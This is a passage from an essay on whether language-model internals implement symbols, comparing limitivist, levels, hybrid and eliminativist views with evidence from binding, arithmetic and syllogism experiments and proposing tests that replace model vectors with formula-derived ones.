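The hybrid view also risks becoming unfalsifiable, because researchers can attribute every success to a general mechanism and every failure to specific knowledge. To avoid this, they would have to identify the two sets of components first and then predict the errors. For syllogisms, if the view is right, removing the heads that carry beliefs about the world should stop a model from favouring believable conclusions without impairing its ability to follow the form of an argument.

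### Symbols as a loose summary

Eliminativists would say that even the general mechanism is a convenient fiction. Their best-known example is David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense. Young children often say "went" at first, then start saying "goed" or "wented", and later return to "went". The traditional explanation is that children learn the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely.

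The rule "add -ed" summarises what many connections in the network do together, and nothing in the network corresponds to the rule itself. As Smolensky explains, a young child knows mostly irregular verbs, and the connections that produce "went" work well for those. The child then learns many regular verbs, which strengthen the connections that produce "-ed", and the older connections are no longer strong enough to produce "went". McCoy and colleagues quote a later paper by McClelland and others that calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

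Some findings about transformers fit this reading well. If Llama 3 8B adds with a bag of heuristics, then "adding two variables" summarizes the combined effect of hundreds of neurons. A function vector for "antonym" that changes with the format of the question also looks more like a family of similar states than a single symbol.

Interventions are the main problem for eliminativism. In the experiment by Prakash and colleagues, the pointer theory predicted the answer "beer", although "beer" was not the right answer for either story. A loose summary of the model's ordinary behaviour gives no reason to expect that answer.

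An eliminativist could correctly reply that, in principle, a full description of the weights predicts the same answer, along with all the cases where the pointer theory fails. But nobody can reason from billions of weights to "beer" without something like the pointer theory, and Smolensky argues that we should judge a description by whether it is manageable enough to predict and explain with.

The philosopher Stephen Stich compared symbols to caloric, the fluid scientists thought heat was made of until they learned that heat is the motion of particles. Smolensky answered that thermodynamics, the larger theory of heat, survived and became more precise. Smolensky's comparison seems better for binding IDs. They lack the fixed identity of a symbol in a computer, but statements about what happens when one swaps them are still true. Stich's comparison may be right for addition, where researchers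 disagree about whether there is any single procedure.

### Predictions that separate the views

The four views lead to different expectations about the ways in which a network departs from symbolic behaviour:

| View | Typical errors | Effect of scale and varied data | Effect of removing the deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitivism | Confusion between similar roles or nearby items | Errors shrink towards zero | Little harm if they are noise |
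| Levels view | Common patterns in the training data win over rare ones | Answers improve, but the process need not become symbolic | Could harm ability if the process is subsymbolic |
| Hybrid | Familiar or believable answers win over correct ones | General mechanisms improve, but specific knowledge can still interfere | Harms tasks that need specific knowledge |
| Eliminativism | Different errors in each kind of case | More cases work, without a common code | Harms nearly everything |

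The evidence on errors so far favours different readings for different tasks. Models confuse neighbouring items in a long list, as limitivism predicts, but their preference for believable conclusions in syllogisms fits the hybrid and levels views better.

Size alone doesn't seem to remove the deviations. Pythia models across a nearly thirtyfold range of sizes could bind only a few pairs, while Qwen2.5 3B could bind many more. Varied training data has a clearer effect. It led Li and Webb's transformers to develop a common code for the rule, although a much smaller network developed one even with little variety. If limitivism is right, variety in training is a more promising limit than size. The common code is also awkward for eliminativists, who have no reason to expect one, though it comes from small networks that each learned one task.

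The third prediction is the most informative, and McCoy and colleagues have partly tested it. They replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for a problem with vectors computed from the formula, which removed every deviation from the role-filler structure. Performance barely fell on any of the six tasks. This is strong evidence against eliminativism for those tasks, but they involved arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, where symbols should work best. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the deviations help with less rule-like language, where meanings are fuzzy and words don't combine neatly.

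Ordinary prose would be a better test. Zhang and McCoy's formula left a good deal of the variation in language models' vectors at full stops unexplained, so there may be a lot to remove. Researchers could make the replacement in text that contains both repeated names and idioms, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting each. If the deviations are noise, its predictions should not get worse for either. On the hybrid view, they should worsen much more for idioms than for names, and if eliminativists are right, they should worsen for both. This would first require a version of the formula that finds roles automatically, because nobody can specify them by hand for unrestricted text.
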